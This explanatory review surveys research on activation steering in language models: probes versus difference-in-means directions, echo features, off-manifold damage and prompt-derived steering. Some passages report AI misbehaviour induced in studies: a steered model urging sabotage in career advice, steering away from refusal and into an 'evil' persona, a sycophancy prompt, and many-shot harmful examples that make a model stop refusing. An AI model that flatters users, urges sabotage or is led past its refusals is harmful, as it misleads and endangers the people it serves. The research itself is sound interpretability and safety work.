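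The difference is only about 12 questions out of 120, with 30 for each of the four attributes, so the result is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they learned from activations the model was using to answer many kinds of request, while the reading probes learned from activations specific to naming the attribute.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found that the difference-in-means direction had more causal influence on the output than the others it tested, although the effects were fairly small in the middle layers.

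The comparisons by Zou, by Marks and Tegmark, and by Li are good evidence that the choice of direction matters. In each, the researchers changed only the direction, not the model or the form of the intervention, and the amount of control changed considerably. The model could evidently respond to the concept at the layers they edited, but pushing along the probe's direction was a poor way to produce that response.

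Difference-in-means does not always find the right direction either. Marks and Tegmark first learned a truth direction from statements that one number is larger than another, then added statements that one number is smaller. The added data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish claims. But on the 13B model, the effects of difference-in-means fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and from 0.79 to 0.53. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and could not explain it.

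### Echo features

Wattenberg and Viégas did not find the discrepancy shocking, since a probe can easily pick up spurious or redundant correlations. But they proposed a reason it might be especially common in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.

Wattenberg and Viégas start from a limitation of the linear representation hypothesis. If an activation is just a sum of concept vectors, a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck have the same representation. A network can avoid this by multiplying one of the vectors by a fixed matrix $A$ before adding it, so that the sum becomes $x + Ay$ and the order matters. Attention layers do something similar when they add information from an earlier token to the current one. If $A$ is a random rotation, $Av$ will be nearly perpendicular to $v$, so the same concept will have two quite different vectors. Wattenberg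 and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. An SAE would probably list them as separate features.

They illustrate the consequences with toxic language. Imagine a layer that does nothing except add information about the previous token:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Here $t_i$ is the activation at token $i$ before the layer and $t_i'$ is the activation after it. Let $v$ be the direction for toxicity before the layer. After the layer, $t_i'$ contains $v$ if the current word is toxic, $Av$ if the previous word was toxic, and $v + Av$ if both are.

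A probe trained on tokens from all over the text could learn to use both vectors:

$$P(x) = \langle x,\; v + Av\rangle$$

Another researcher might train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless word like "and". The current word is then never toxic, so the probe learns to detect toxicity only in the word before it:

$$Q(x) = \langle x,\; Av\rangle$$

Both probes could predict toxicity well on the tokens they were trained for. But suppose the second researcher tries to make the model more polite by subtracting $Av$ from every activation. This leaves $v$ untouched, and the toxicity of the current word may well have more influence on the next word than the toxicity of the previous one. The best edit would probably be

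$$\tilde{t} = t' - c_1 v - c_2 Av$$

with different values for $c_1$ and $c_2$.

For example, suppose that the next word's toxicity rises by 3 for each unit of $v$ in the activation and by 1 for each unit of $Av$, and that the two vectors are perpendicular. An edit of length one then lowers toxicity by 1 along the direction of $Q$ and by about 2.8 along the direction of $P$. The best edit of that length mixes $v$ and $Av$ in a ratio of 3 to 1 and lowers toxicity by about 3.2. Neither probe could learn this ratio from its labels, because it depends on what the later layers do.

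If echo features are common, researchers can't just take a steering vector from an SAE's dictionary. They would have to experiment to find the right combination of features for the same concept.

Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative but plausible, given how transformers work. They suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto redundant partners, which would be strong evidence for echo features. The dashboard results are at least compatible with the idea, since probes trained on different tokens detected the same attribute but steered the model differently. But Chen and colleagues' explanation fits those results just as well.

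### Reading a signal and writing it

A simpler argument comes from neuroscience and doesn't depend on how transformers combine tokens. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) compares an engineer building a brain-computer interface, who needs to decode brain states accurately, with a surgeon, who needs to know which tissue is involved in a function to avoid cutting it. A classifier may decode accurately enough for the engineer even though its weights would mislead the surgeon about which tissue is involved.

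Their simplest example has two sensors. The first records the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $n$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The same arithmetic applies to activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(s + n, n)$, where $s$ is the amount of coffee and $n$ is the amount of morning. With 3 units of coffee and 2 of morning, the activation is (5, 2). The weights (1, −1) recover the amount of coffee exactly, because 5 − 2 = 3, and they do so for any $s$ and $n$. The second number contains no information about coffee by itself. It has a large weight only because subtracting it cancels the morning in the first number.

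Haufe and colleagues were concerned with reading signals, but the example also shows what happens when we add the same weights to the activation. Adding (1, −1) gives (6, 1), which represents 5 units of coffee and 1 of morning, so coffee has gone up by 2 and morning has gone down by 1. Adding (1, 0) gives (6, 2), which represents 4 units of coffee and leaves morning at 2. To change coffee alone, we therefore have to add (1, 0), even though it is the worse detector of coffee. Used as a detector, (1, 0) would score a text with no coffee and 5 units of morning as highly as our example.

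Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) the extraction filter and (1, 0) the activation pattern. The filter is the set of weights that recovers the signal, and the pattern is the trace that the signal leaves in the data. Their formula converts a filter $w$ into a pattern $a$ by multiplying it by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers in the activation vary together:

$$a \propto \Sigma w$$

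If coffee and morning vary independently, each with a variance of 1, then

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter is even more misleading in another of their examples, where the best classifier gives a sensor with no information about the two classes twice the weight of the sensor that distinguishes them. This weighting raises the correlation with the correct class from 0.83 to 0.92.

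However, the coffee example by itself explains side effects better than it explains weak control, because adding the filter raised the amount of coffee by more than adding the pattern did. Whether a probe's direction steers weakly depends on how the later layers read the activation. If they also subtract the second number from the first, the filter is the most efficient direction to push. If they read only the first number, an edit of length one along the filter raises what they read by 0.71, compared with 1 for the pattern. The argument therefore also has to assume that the later layers read the concept differently from the probe. The results of Zou and colleagues and of Li and colleagues suggest that this is often true.

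### Probe weights, averages and SAE features

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to neural networks. A linear probe is a filter, and difference-in-means is a pattern. Suppose coffee texts contain on average 4 more units of coffee than other texts, but the same amount of morning. The average activations then differ by (4, 0), which is the direction of the pattern, however much morning varies between texts. A probe tilts away from anything that varies for other reasons. The two directions coincide only if activations vary equally in every direction.

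This also seems to hold for language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes on two models and found that the pattern was almost identical to difference-in-means, while the probes' weights pointed in quite different directions.

Difference-in-means finds the pattern only if the examples are balanced. If the coffee texts also contain 1 more unit of morning on average, the difference becomes (5, 1), and adding it to an activation increases both concepts. The filter (1, −1) would still measure the amount of coffee perfectly. A researcher who judged the two directions by detection alone would prefer the filter even more strongly.

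Marks and Tegmark explain their results in a similar way. When another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference. They therefore correct difference-in-means for this overlap when they classify new statements of the same kind, but not when they intervene.

The best way to remove a concept is to measure it with the filter and then subtract that amount of the pattern. For (5, 2), the filter gives 3, and subtracting 3 times the pattern leaves (2, 2), which is no coffee and the original 2 units of morning. Using the filter for both steps gives (3.5, 3.5), which removes the coffee but raises morning from 2 to 3.5. This increase is larger for texts with more coffee, so a new probe could still partly detect which texts were about coffee. Fel and colleagues point out that LEACE, an established method for erasing concepts, measures with the filter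 and subtracts the pattern.

Fel and colleagues also tested the two kinds of direction while training an image classifier to recognise birds without relying on the background. The results improved steadily as they moved from the filter toward the pattern. Because they were training an image model, not steering a language model, the experiment supports the general argument more than it supports any claim about chatbots.

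SAEs contain both kinds of vector. Fel and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen, note that the encoder works as a filter because it detects a feature, while the decoder works as a pattern because it writes the feature back. Clamping uses each for its proper purpose, measuring with the encoder and editing with the decoder. Wu and colleagues also steered with decoder directions in AxBench, but the SAEs still did worse than difference-in-means, so using the pattern is not enough to make steering work well.

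Noise in the training data can make a probe's direction still worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that use linear regression to predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. They split the activations into perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated, and showed that the probe's weight on each is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

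where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, cov is their covariance with the number to predict, and $n$ is the number of examples. The term $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights.

Suppose that one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the birth year, while a second has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that is due to chance. Without regularisation, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the second. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01, and the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the first.

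In Llama 2 7B, Emneby and colleagues found that the unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, but changing activations along its direction had almost no effect on the decade the model predicted. Their theory covers only regression on continuous numbers, whereas most probes sort texts into classes, so it may not explain why the probes in AxBench steer weakly.

### Weak control and broken text

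The view that probes find the wrong directions is most convincing when an intervention does little and the output stays intact. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Gemma 2 9B judged factual statements as True or False after being instructed to answer deceptively. Of the 100 SAE features most closely aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so broken output doesn't explain the weak effect of the probe's features, although a one-word answer leaves little room for incoherence.

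Improving the direction can also bring steering closer to prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, the filtered directions of Xenos and colleagues closed about two-thirds of the gap between difference-in-means and prompting. Replacing a probe with difference-in-means helps much less, and in AxBench it closed less than a fifth of the gap between the probe and prompting.

This view is a weaker explanation of why steering damages the text. If the later layers didn't use the probe's direction, pushing along it should have had no effect. But in tests by Bhalla and colleagues, pushing hard along it made Gemma 2 repeat itself. Pushing hard along the difference-in-means direction, which should be closer to the right one, did the same. Even with ReFT-r1, which is trained to find directions that control the model, stronger steering made responses less relevant.

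A direction that controls the model better can even disturb the rest of its behaviour more. Li and colleagues measured how well LLaMA-7B still predicted ordinary web text after each intervention. The model's average prediction error rose from 2.16 without intervention to 2.21 with the probes' directions and 2.41 with difference-in-means. Difference-in-means also improved the truthfulness score much more, but the error still rose nearly twice as much per unit of improvement. This comparison is not entirely fair, since the damage may grow faster than the benefit as the edits get stronger.

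A wrong direction could contribute to the damage through its side effects. If we add ten times the filter to the activation (5, 2), we get (15, −8), which represents 23 units of coffee and −8 of morning. No ordinary text contains a negative amount of morning, so the later layers have never processed such an activation. Adding ten times the pattern leaves morning at 2, but it still raises coffee from 3 units to 13, which may be far more than any real text contains.

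## The view that the intervention pushes the model out of its normal states

An edit can damage the model's output even when the model uses the chosen direction to represent the concept. A large push along that direction produces an off-distribution activation, which the later layers never learned to turn into good text.

This view would explain why strong steering damages the text along almost any direction, including ReFT-r1's, while prompting does so little damage. A prompt is text, so it produces the kind of activations that the later layers were trained to process. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this view among several hypotheses and adds that the strength needed to change the output may vary from prompt to prompt, so a setting that is too weak for one prompt could push the model out of its normal range on another.

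### A usable range of strengths

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported the first systematic tests of feature steering on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political views, using factors from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and a set of medical questions. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. We would expect this if the damage depended mainly on the size of the push and not on the concept.

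Within the range, steering changed the model's answers. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered an overall bias score by about 3%. But it also had side effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the immigration feature.

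These side effects appeared at strengths that left exam accuracy mostly intact, so a broken computation is not the obvious explanation. A feature that affects several related topics would also produce them. Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had identified the features by the texts that activate them, not by the behaviour they produce. It still suspected that adding a constant could create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

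Later work also found damage that did not depend on the chosen feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, lowered its scores on benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning. Refusals did not cause the drop, because the model never refused a benchmark question. Steering with an unrelated feature lowered the scores by a similar amount.

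Exam scores may also make the usable range look wider than it is. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two models toward and away from six personas and found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict when the text would become incoherent. On Qwen2.5-7B, a test of instruction-following did not detect the early stages of incoherence. Amplifying a trait also reduced coherence sooner and more steeply than suppressing it. This fits the view well, because amplification produces extremes that are rare in ordinary text, while suppression at first only makes the model more neutral.

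Side effects can also depend on a model's training. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes suppressed them in pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in finetuned models.

Some broken text, however, appears without any intervention. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a study of long passages of generated fiction, a judge classed 50% of passages as degenerate with neither steering nor prompting, against 65% under constant steering and 44% under prompting. The baseline is this high because the model's errors build up as it continues from its own text.

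### A formula for the damage

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) formalised this view mathematically in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that the activations a language model handles reliably lie on or near a manifold, a smooth set with far fewer dimensions than the whole activation space, like a curved sheet of paper in a room. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the manifold. The further the activation gets from the manifold, the less reliably the later layers can decode it.

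They measured two effects of steering on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each query they had a pair of answers, one that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities of the two answers, then

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

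Preference measures which of two answers is more probable, and utility measures their combined probability. As the intervention's strength increased, preference first rose almost linearly and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

To explain both curves, Xu and colleagues introduce a validity factor $D$, which is 1 when the later layers can decode the activation fully and approaches 0 as it moves away from the manifold:

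$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far the activation can move before validity drops much, and $p$ sets how steeply it then drops. Positive and negative strengths each have their own three constants. Preference and utility are then

$$\text{preference} = (k\alpha + \beta)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = c\,D(\alpha) + d$$

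where $k$ measures how well the steering direction matches the concept and the other letters are constants.

If $\alpha_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$, validity is 0.8 at a strength of 1, 0.5 at 2, and 0.2 at 4. If also $k = 1$ and $\beta$ and $b$ are zero, preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at the same strengths. Beyond a strength of 2, stronger steering therefore produces less of the concept and worse text. Something similar happened at the earlier layers in AxBench, where very strong steering made the concept less visible. With $p = 1/2$, preference would level off instead of falling.

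The curves fitted the measurements closely. $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was above 0.95 in most settings and never below 0.83. This supports the account less than it seems to, because the fit does not use any measurement of how far an activation is from the manifold. Xu and colleagues assumed that validity falls with distance from the manifold, picked a convenient formula for the fall, and then chose the constants that best matched the data. With three constants on each side of zero and two more for utility, the formula could fit many smooth curves that peak near zero, whatever caused them.

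The utility measure is also indirect. If steering led the model to write an equally good review in different words, the two prepared answers would become less probable and utility would fall.

Xu and colleagues also trained a steering vector to increase preference while keeping both answers probable. On ten AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.06 for difference-in-means. Both methods push activations along a straight line, so such a push can steer the model without ruining the text, and the amount of damage depends partly on the direction.

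### How the effects grow with strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive the effects of steering from a much simpler model. It turns each text into a vector $h$ and multiplies $h$ by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that each text contains only one concept, and that the model has perfectly learned the probabilities in its training data. They steer the model by adding $\alpha$ times a difference-in-means vector to $h$.

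As the intervention strength $\alpha$ grows, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens become more probable up to a point, then less probable as a few tokens take up most of the probability. Tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens within it, so over some range of strengths the model can favour the concept while still spreading probability over a variety of words.

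They also derived how much worse the model gets at predicting ordinary text. The measure is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens that actually come next. For small $\alpha$ it increases by approximately

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\text{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often text $j$ occurs. $M$ compares how probable a token is after texts with the concept and after texts without it, on a logarithmic scale, and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ is its variance over the tokens that could follow text $j$. If half of the probability goes to tokens with $M = 1$ and half to tokens with $M = -1$, the variance is 1. A strength of 0.2 then raises the cross-entropy by 0.02, and a strength of 0.4 raises it by 0.08.

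Doubling a small steering strength quadruples the damage but only about doubles the gain in concept probability. Weak steering therefore does relatively little damage, which could explain why Anthropic found a usable range of strengths.

However, this simplified model has no later layers that an unfamiliar activation could disrupt. Its predictions get worse only because they started out perfect, so any change makes them worse. An instruction to talk about coffee would also make a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. So a rise in prediction error, such as the one that truthfulness steering caused in LLaMA-7B, is not by itself good evidence that an intervention has pushed the model out of its normal states.

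Real transformers do have later layers, and they rescale the activation to a standard size before computing the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when $\alpha$ is very large, the added vector swamps everything else. The final scores approach

$$\text{LN}(v)\,W^\top$$

where LN is the rescaling step and $W$ is the unembedding matrix. The prompt does not appear in this expression, so the model would give the same scores to the same tokens whatever the user had written. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, it will repeat that token forever. This could be why Gemma 2 wrote "initially" over and over when Bhalla and colleagues pushed it hard along a difference-in-means direction.

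Tests on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest without steering, rose with steering in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths. The probability of the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, but for some models and concepts the most probable token became a full stop or a dash, and the text degenerated. The theory describes real models better under very weak or very strong steering than in the range between, which is the range people want to use.

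### States that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt can put a model into the same state as steering does. The function from prompts to activations is therefore non-surjective, meaning that there are activations no prompt produces.

Let $\tilde r_i$ be the steered activation at token $i$ of one prompt, and let $r'_k$ be the ordinary activation at token $k$ of another. Both depend on the model's weights, $\Theta$, so the squared distance between them does too:

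$$g(\Theta) = \|r'_k(\Theta) - \tilde r_i(\Theta)\|^2$$

A match means that $g$ is zero. For common choices of network components, $g$ is a real-analytic function, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random point has no chance of landing in. For example, $(x - y)^2$ is zero only on the line $x = y$, which a random point in the plane almost surely misses. Mishra and colleagues construct a setting of the weights for which the two activations differ, which is enough to show that $g$ is not zero everywhere.

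Models start training from random weights, and an earlier result shows that the argument still holds after a finite number of training steps. The argument also covers difference-in-means vectors, since these are computed from activations and so also depend smoothly on the weights. One could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but it would almost surely fail to match at the next token.

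The researchers also looked for matching prompts in three models with about one billion parameters or fewer. They steered the activations from ten harmful requests away from refusal and those from ten ordinary questions toward an "evil" persona. Then they used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. SipIt recovered every original prompt from the unsteered activations but failed at the first token with the steered ones.

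When they instead took the closest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back. In one case, a user asked for career advice and steering made Llama 3.2 1B recommend sabotage, whereas without steering it advised setting clear goals. The closest prompt to the steered activations was the user's original question, word for word. The steered activations were far from those of every candidate prompt, but no other prompt was closer than the original.

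Another test used prompts with up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new one. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations were even further from the steered ones than without examples. Prompting and steering can evidently produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

This result matters for safety testing, because a model that misbehaves under steering might not misbehave under any prompt. But it does not explain why steering makes text incoherent. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so their activations form a countable set of isolated points in a continuous space. Almost any change to an activation therefore creates a state that no prompt could produce, even adding a millionth of a steering vector, which would have no visible effect on the output. The steered models in these tests also wrote fluent answers from such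 states.

To explain incoherence, we therefore need to know how far an activation is from the normal ones and how the later layers process the difference. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt could produce an activation close to a steered one, even if not identical. Their proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, although computers round them, but their experiments gave similar results on a compressed model with coarser rounding.

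### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined when it matters that an intervention produces unusual activations. They first measured how three common kinds of intervention affect activations, including mean-difference edits and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions. All three moved activations away from the natural distribution, even when the interventions had the expected effect on behaviour.

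Some of these departures are harmless because the next computation ignores them. If a layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh + W\delta = Wh$$

The layer's output is the same however large $\delta$ is. An edit can also be harmless if later layers use only part of the information. For example, if their output depends only on whether the amount of coffee is positive, raising it from 3 to 30 has no effect on them, even if no text has ever produced 30.

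Other departures activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive for ordinary inputs. Their example is a small network that sorts activations of four numbers into classes A and B. It has three hidden units and chooses class A if any of them is active. The third unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

The natural examples of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit outputs zero for all four. Each of these class A examples activates one of the other two units, and the class B examples activate neither.

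The difference-in-means vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first example of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A, as intended. But the first two units are still inactive. The output comes entirely from the third unit, which now has a value of 0.5 but is inactive on every natural example of either class. Moving the edited activation back among the natural examples of class A switches the third unit off, and the network no longer classifies the activation as A.

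A researcher who looked only at the output could wrongly conclude that an intervention had worked through the network's usual mechanism. Suppose steering makes a language model talk about coffee. This shows that the later layers respond to the edit, but not that they respond as they do to ordinary text about coffee.

The activated unit can also cause problems in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a fourth hidden unit whose value depends on the context. When that value is 0.9, the network does not choose C for a natural input, but it does after the same edit as before. A steering vector that seems safe on one set of prompts could similarly fail on another. Testing every context is impossible, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling which departures are harmful. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the purpose, since a hidden pathway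 that produces good text would mislead an interpretability researcher but might not bother a user.

### Distance, direction and curvature

Experiments on real models confirm that the size of an edit does not by itself determine its effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another, for example from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2 0.5B, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. This pattern did not appear in models with random weights, and the jumps generally became sharper with training and model size. A small edit can therefore have almost no effect while a slightly larger one changes the output completely. Gemma models were an exception.

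The effect of an intervention also depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in six models toward various directions while keeping their length constant. Small changes had little effect in any of the models, but the models were more sensitive to directions for single concepts, such as wealth or gender, than to mixtures of two. For wealth and gender in Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve implies that an even mixture has to move the activation about 6% further to have the same effect, if the two directions are equally effective alone. The difference is small, but random directions showed no such pattern. This suggests that the later layers correct for random noise better than for changes along concept directions, which are the changes that steering makes.

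SAE reconstructions can also disrupt a model's predictions more than their distance from the original activations would suggest. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites work by Gurnee, who replaced early activations with either an SAE's reconstruction or a random vector equally far from the original, and found that the reconstruction changed the predictions more.

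The best causal evidence that leaving the manifold does harm comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. A straight line between two days on opposite sides of the loop passes through the middle, where no day is represented.

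They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along such a line, and with each of 50 points along the curve. On the curve, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. On the line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and tokens unrelated to the question sometimes became more probable than any single day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs on the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those on the line.

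The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring these to lie on the curve. The activations they found followed the curve much better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. This makes it less likely that the first result merely reflected how they had drawn the curve.

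These experiments separate the shape of the path from the choice of concept, since both paths start and end at the same activations. But the tasks have one-word answers and a simple known order, and it's not clear what the corresponding curve would be for honesty or for talking about coffee. Some researchers are trying to learn the normal region from data instead, for example with the generative model of activations in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), which can move a steered activation back toward that region.

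Some effective interventions stay within the normal range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) changed activations in Gemma 3 to find out where the model computes how confident it is. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths between 0.91 and 1.10 times theirs, which is within the natural variation between prompts. Edits of about the same size at different tokens had different effects, so general disruption can't explain the results. However, an activation can pass both checks and still contain a combination of features that never occurs in ordinary text.

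This view is also a weaker explanation for cases where steering simply doesn't work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classified the cases in which steering did not make the target token the model's top prediction. Depending on the model family, 10 to 27% of these failures occurred where the model was highly sensitive to small changes in its activations. The most common kind of failure, accounting for 30 to 90% of cases, occurred when the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper's explanation is that the model does not represent the concept for that prompt, which a more careful push would not fix.

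## The view that a prompt does what a fixed vector cannot

A prompt also changes the model's activations, yet it rarely damages the text. On this view, this is because a prompt acts through attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from earlier tokens. Its effect can therefore vary with the token, the layer and what the model has already written. An instruction to mention coffee, for example, can have a large effect where the model is about to choose a topic and almost none in the middle of a word. Standard steering, by contrast, adds the same vector at every token.

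The problem is clearest with instructions about format. To answer in JSON, a common data format, the model has to write an opening bracket at the start, quotation marks around each name and a closing bracket at the end. A fixed vector that makes an opening bracket more likely will do so at every token, unless later layers compute where the bracket belongs.

### Measuring what a prompt does to activations

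Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as an intervention and measure it. They first have the model write a response $y$ to a question $x$ with an instruction in the prompt. Then they run the model on the same question and response without the instruction, and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = h_i(\text{instruction}, x, y) - h_i(x, y)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$ of the response. Adding $\Delta_i$ at each token of the second run would restore the prompted activations at that layer exactly.

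In one test, a prompt instructed Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic. When a user complained that holidays had become too commercial, the model praised the user's courage and self-awareness. The size of $\Delta_i$ varied greatly from token to token. It was largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and close to zero at some other tokens. Other models and traits gave similar results.

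The effect also varied between layers, with some adding a lot and others adding almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier research had found best for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one right after it. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared pairs of prompts and found that the difference between their activations grew with depth.

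### A vector whose strength depends on the token

Constant steering would imitate a prompt perfectly if the prompt pushed every token along the same direction and equally hard. The measurements rule out the second condition. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore keep a single direction $z$ but let its strength depend on the token's own activation:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

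Suppose $w \cdot h_i + b$ is 4 for a token at the start of a sentence and −1 for a token in the middle of a word. With $\alpha = 1$, the first token receives $4z$ and the second receives nothing. This is called a prompt steering replacement model. The intervention is rank-1 because every change is a multiple of $z$. It also separates detection from control, since $w$ determines where to steer and $z$ determines what to add, and the two can point in different directions.

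Training a replacement for a persona starts with 1,000 responses generated with instructions that ask for that persona. Only responses that a judge rates as both coherent and in character are kept, so the replacement learns only from prompts that worked. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ to minimise the squared difference between the steered and the prompted activations, at the steered layer and all later ones. A second version has its own $w$, $b$ and $z$ at every layer, all trained together.

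The table compares these models with fixed vectors trained in the same way. For the evil, sycophantic and hallucination-prone personas, the researchers adjusted the strength of each intervention until its output was as coherent as with prompting, then scored how strongly the persona came through from 0 to 100. The AxBench scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Personas, Llama 3B | Personas, Llama 8B | Personas, Qwen 7B | AxBench, Gemma 2B | AxBench, Gemma 9B |
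|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Token-dependent, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Token-dependent, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

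The token-dependent model that steers at all layers beat prompting in every column. Most of its advantage over difference-in-means came from learning from the prompt's own effect and steering at every layer, rather than from varying the strength. Fixed vectors at all layers did nearly as well, and on Llama 3B they did better. The claim that fixed vectors cannot do what a prompt does is therefore too strong for topics and personas.

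One reason may be that the later layers turn an even push into an uneven one. Heyman and Vandeputte measured a method's error as the distance between the change it makes and the change the prompt makes, divided by the size of the prompt's change, so not steering gives an error of 1. Right after a fixed push at a single layer, the error was above 1, meaning the activations were further from the prompted ones than with no steering. A few layers later, it fell below 1. For sycophancy in Llama 3B, from layer 10 onward, the token-dependent model at all layers came closer to the prompt than differently worded instructions for the same trait came to each other.

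On AxBench with Gemma 2B, the all-layer model scored higher than prompting for expressing the concept (1.06 compared with 0.72) but lower for relevance to the user's request (1.43 compared with 1.76). When Yang and colleagues tested the same method on Gemma 2 9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, but it lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

### Instructions that one direction cannot carry

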